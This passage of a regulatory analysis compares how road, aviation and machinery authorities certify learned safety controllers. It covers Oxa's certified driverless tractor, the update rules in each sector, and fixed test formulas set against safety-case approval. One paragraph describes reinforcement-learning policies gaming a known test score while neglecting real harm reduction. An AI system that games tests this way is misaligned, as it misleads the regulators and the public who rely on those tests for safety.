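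The meaning of "self-evolving" is less clear. Read literally, it covers only a policy that keeps learning in use, but a frozen network raises most of the same problems of traceability and testing. The industry seems to expect a broader reading that includes frozen networks. *Oxa autonomous tractor secures EU certification for AI safety* (Browning, 2026) quotes Paul Newman, chief executive of the British company Oxa, as saying that machinery relying on machine learning for safety "can no longer be self-declared". A cautious developer would plan for an independent assessment of a frozen policy too.

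The Regulation also forbids self-evolving control systems from making the machine act outside its defined task and area of movement, and it requires that people be able to correct the machine at all times. The manufacturer's risk assessment must cover how the machine's behaviour is meant to evolve. The machine must also record data on its safety-related decisions, and the manufacturer keeps this data for a year.

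The EU's AI Act adds a second set of rules. It classes an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products that need independent assessment. In the text adopted in 2024, the Act's own duties apply directly to such systems in machinery, including risk management, record-keeping, human oversight and robustness. For aircraft and road vehicles, the requirements apply through each sector's own law. Article 108 provides for this in aviation, and EASA presents NPA 2025-07 as its response.

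The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk AI systems in regulated products were originally due to apply from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to August 2028 at the latest, so developers should not rely on the Act's 2024 text alone when planning.

### The certification of Oxa's tractor

In December 2026, Oxa announced that TÜV SÜD had certified its driverless terminal tractor, which moves trailers around ports and industrial yards, under the new Machinery Regulation. The company describes it as the first machinery TÜV SÜD has certified in which AI performs safety functions, according to Business Quarter's *British autonomous technology secures EU certification* (2026).

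The assessment covered perception, collision avoidance and protection against cyberattacks. In its published account, Oxa does not report using reinforcement learning to train any part of the tractor. The certificate is therefore evidence that an assessor will accept machine learning in a safety function, but not that one has accepted a reinforcement-learning controller. Oxa has not published a failure rate or the safety argument, so outsiders cannot tell what evidence persuaded the assessor.

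The approval covers one specified vehicle configuration. Oxa takes responsibility as manufacturer for the whole tractor, instead of supplying only the driving software. This closes a common gap, in which the vehicle maker and the software supplier each assume the other has dealt with a hazard. Operators still have to assess the risks at their own sites. The first tractors are going to Dubai, so the earliest experience in service will come from a port where the European rules do not apply.

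Earlier approvals of similar tractors differed in what was assessed. In July 2025, TÜV SÜD (2025) announced that it had assessed the safety and cybersecurity concept of a tractor made by Fernride, as a step towards approval under the old Directive. EVMagz reports that Embotech received a full type-examination certificate for a driverless tractor used on fenced-off sites. A buyer told that a vehicle is "certified" should ask whether the assessor examined the company's process, a design concept or the finished machine, and which functions the assessment covered.

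### Evidence, assessors and updates compared

| | Road vehicles | Aviation | Machinery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main evidence | Safety case, management audit, tests in simulation, on tracks and on roads | Requirements, training records, verification, link to the aircraft's safety assessment | Risk assessment, technical documents, examination of the machine |
| Who checks | Approval authority and its technical experts, or the manufacturer itself in the United States | Aviation authority | Notified body for learned safety functions, otherwise usually the manufacturer |
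| Updates | Manufacturer checks whether approved properties change, and if so returns to the authority | Major design changes need approval | Notified body must approve changes that may affect compliance |

The biggest practical difference is who does the checking. An aviation authority follows a design closely for years, whereas notified bodies are businesses that manufacturers choose and pay. This gives notified bodies some incentive to be lenient, although the country that authorised one can withdraw its authorisation. Both kinds of assessor need people who understand learned controllers. In its September paper, EASA advises authorities to ask what expertise and access to test evidence they need, and what they should leave to independent assessors.

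Regulators in all three sectors approve a particular design and then control changes to it. This suits a frozen policy, but a developer would find it hard to argue that retraining is only a minor change. A developer who retrains every month would need either a monthly approval or an advance agreement on which changes are acceptable and which tests each new version must pass. A policy that learns continuously fits none of the three approval systems unless the safety claim is based on a fixed safeguard.

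Requirements for monitoring after approval also differ. The UN rules make it central to the case for allowing a driverless car on the road. EASA expects operators to look for falling performance and for data that drift from those used in development. Machinery law relies more on the assessment before sale, though the Regulation requires a log of safety-software versions to be kept for five years after each upload. Investigators could use the log to identify which policy was running when an accident happened.

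### Fixed tests or a safety argument

An older UN rule shows what a prescriptive requirement looks like. UN Regulation No. 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways. If another vehicle cuts in, the system must avoid a collision whenever

time to collision > v/(2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds

where v is the difference in speed in metres per second. The formula allows 0.35 seconds of delay followed by braking at 6 m/s². If the other vehicle is 10 m/s slower, the limit is 10/12 + 0.35, or about 1.2 seconds.

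This rule applies only to what the car does, so a regulator needs no special knowledge of neural networks. Any competent laboratory can test whether a car complies, and every manufacturer has to meet the same limit. Members of the public can read the rule and object if they think it is too weak. An evaluator can also write it in signal temporal logic and search for violations automatically.

However, a fixed rule covers only the danger it was written for. The formula does not cover a mattress falling off a lorry, for example. A fixed rule also encourages developers to train for the test, and reinforcement learning is very good at exploiting a known score. A policy rewarded only for meeting the formula gains nothing by slowing down before a collision it cannot avoid, although a slower impact could save lives.

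Argument-based approval makes the developer, who knows the machine best, responsible for finding its dangers. The regulator can accept a proof for one controller and a million simulated episodes for another. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) stresses that the UN's new approach has no single performance threshold, so it can cover designs that no regulator has foreseen.

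That flexibility makes approval depend on the reviewers. The developer chooses the claims and usually produces the evidence, and reviewers can miss a weak step in a long document. In the delivery vehicle's safety case, an average appeared to satisfy a limit that applies to each mission. Two authorities could read the same argument and reach opposite decisions, and the public may see none of it. The motoring federation FIA, in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), welcomes the new rules but regards them as the beginning of a framework, not definitive validation of the technology.

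For learned controllers, it is better to require a safety case together with fixed minimum requirements. Regulators can set maximum failure rates and list dangerous situations that every vehicle must handle, while keeping the exact test scenarios secret so that developers cannot train on them. The developer would still have to argue that the vehicle is safe everywhere else in its operational design domain. The UN rules already combine a safety case with physical tests, but they let the manufacturer and the authority decide how much evidence is enough.
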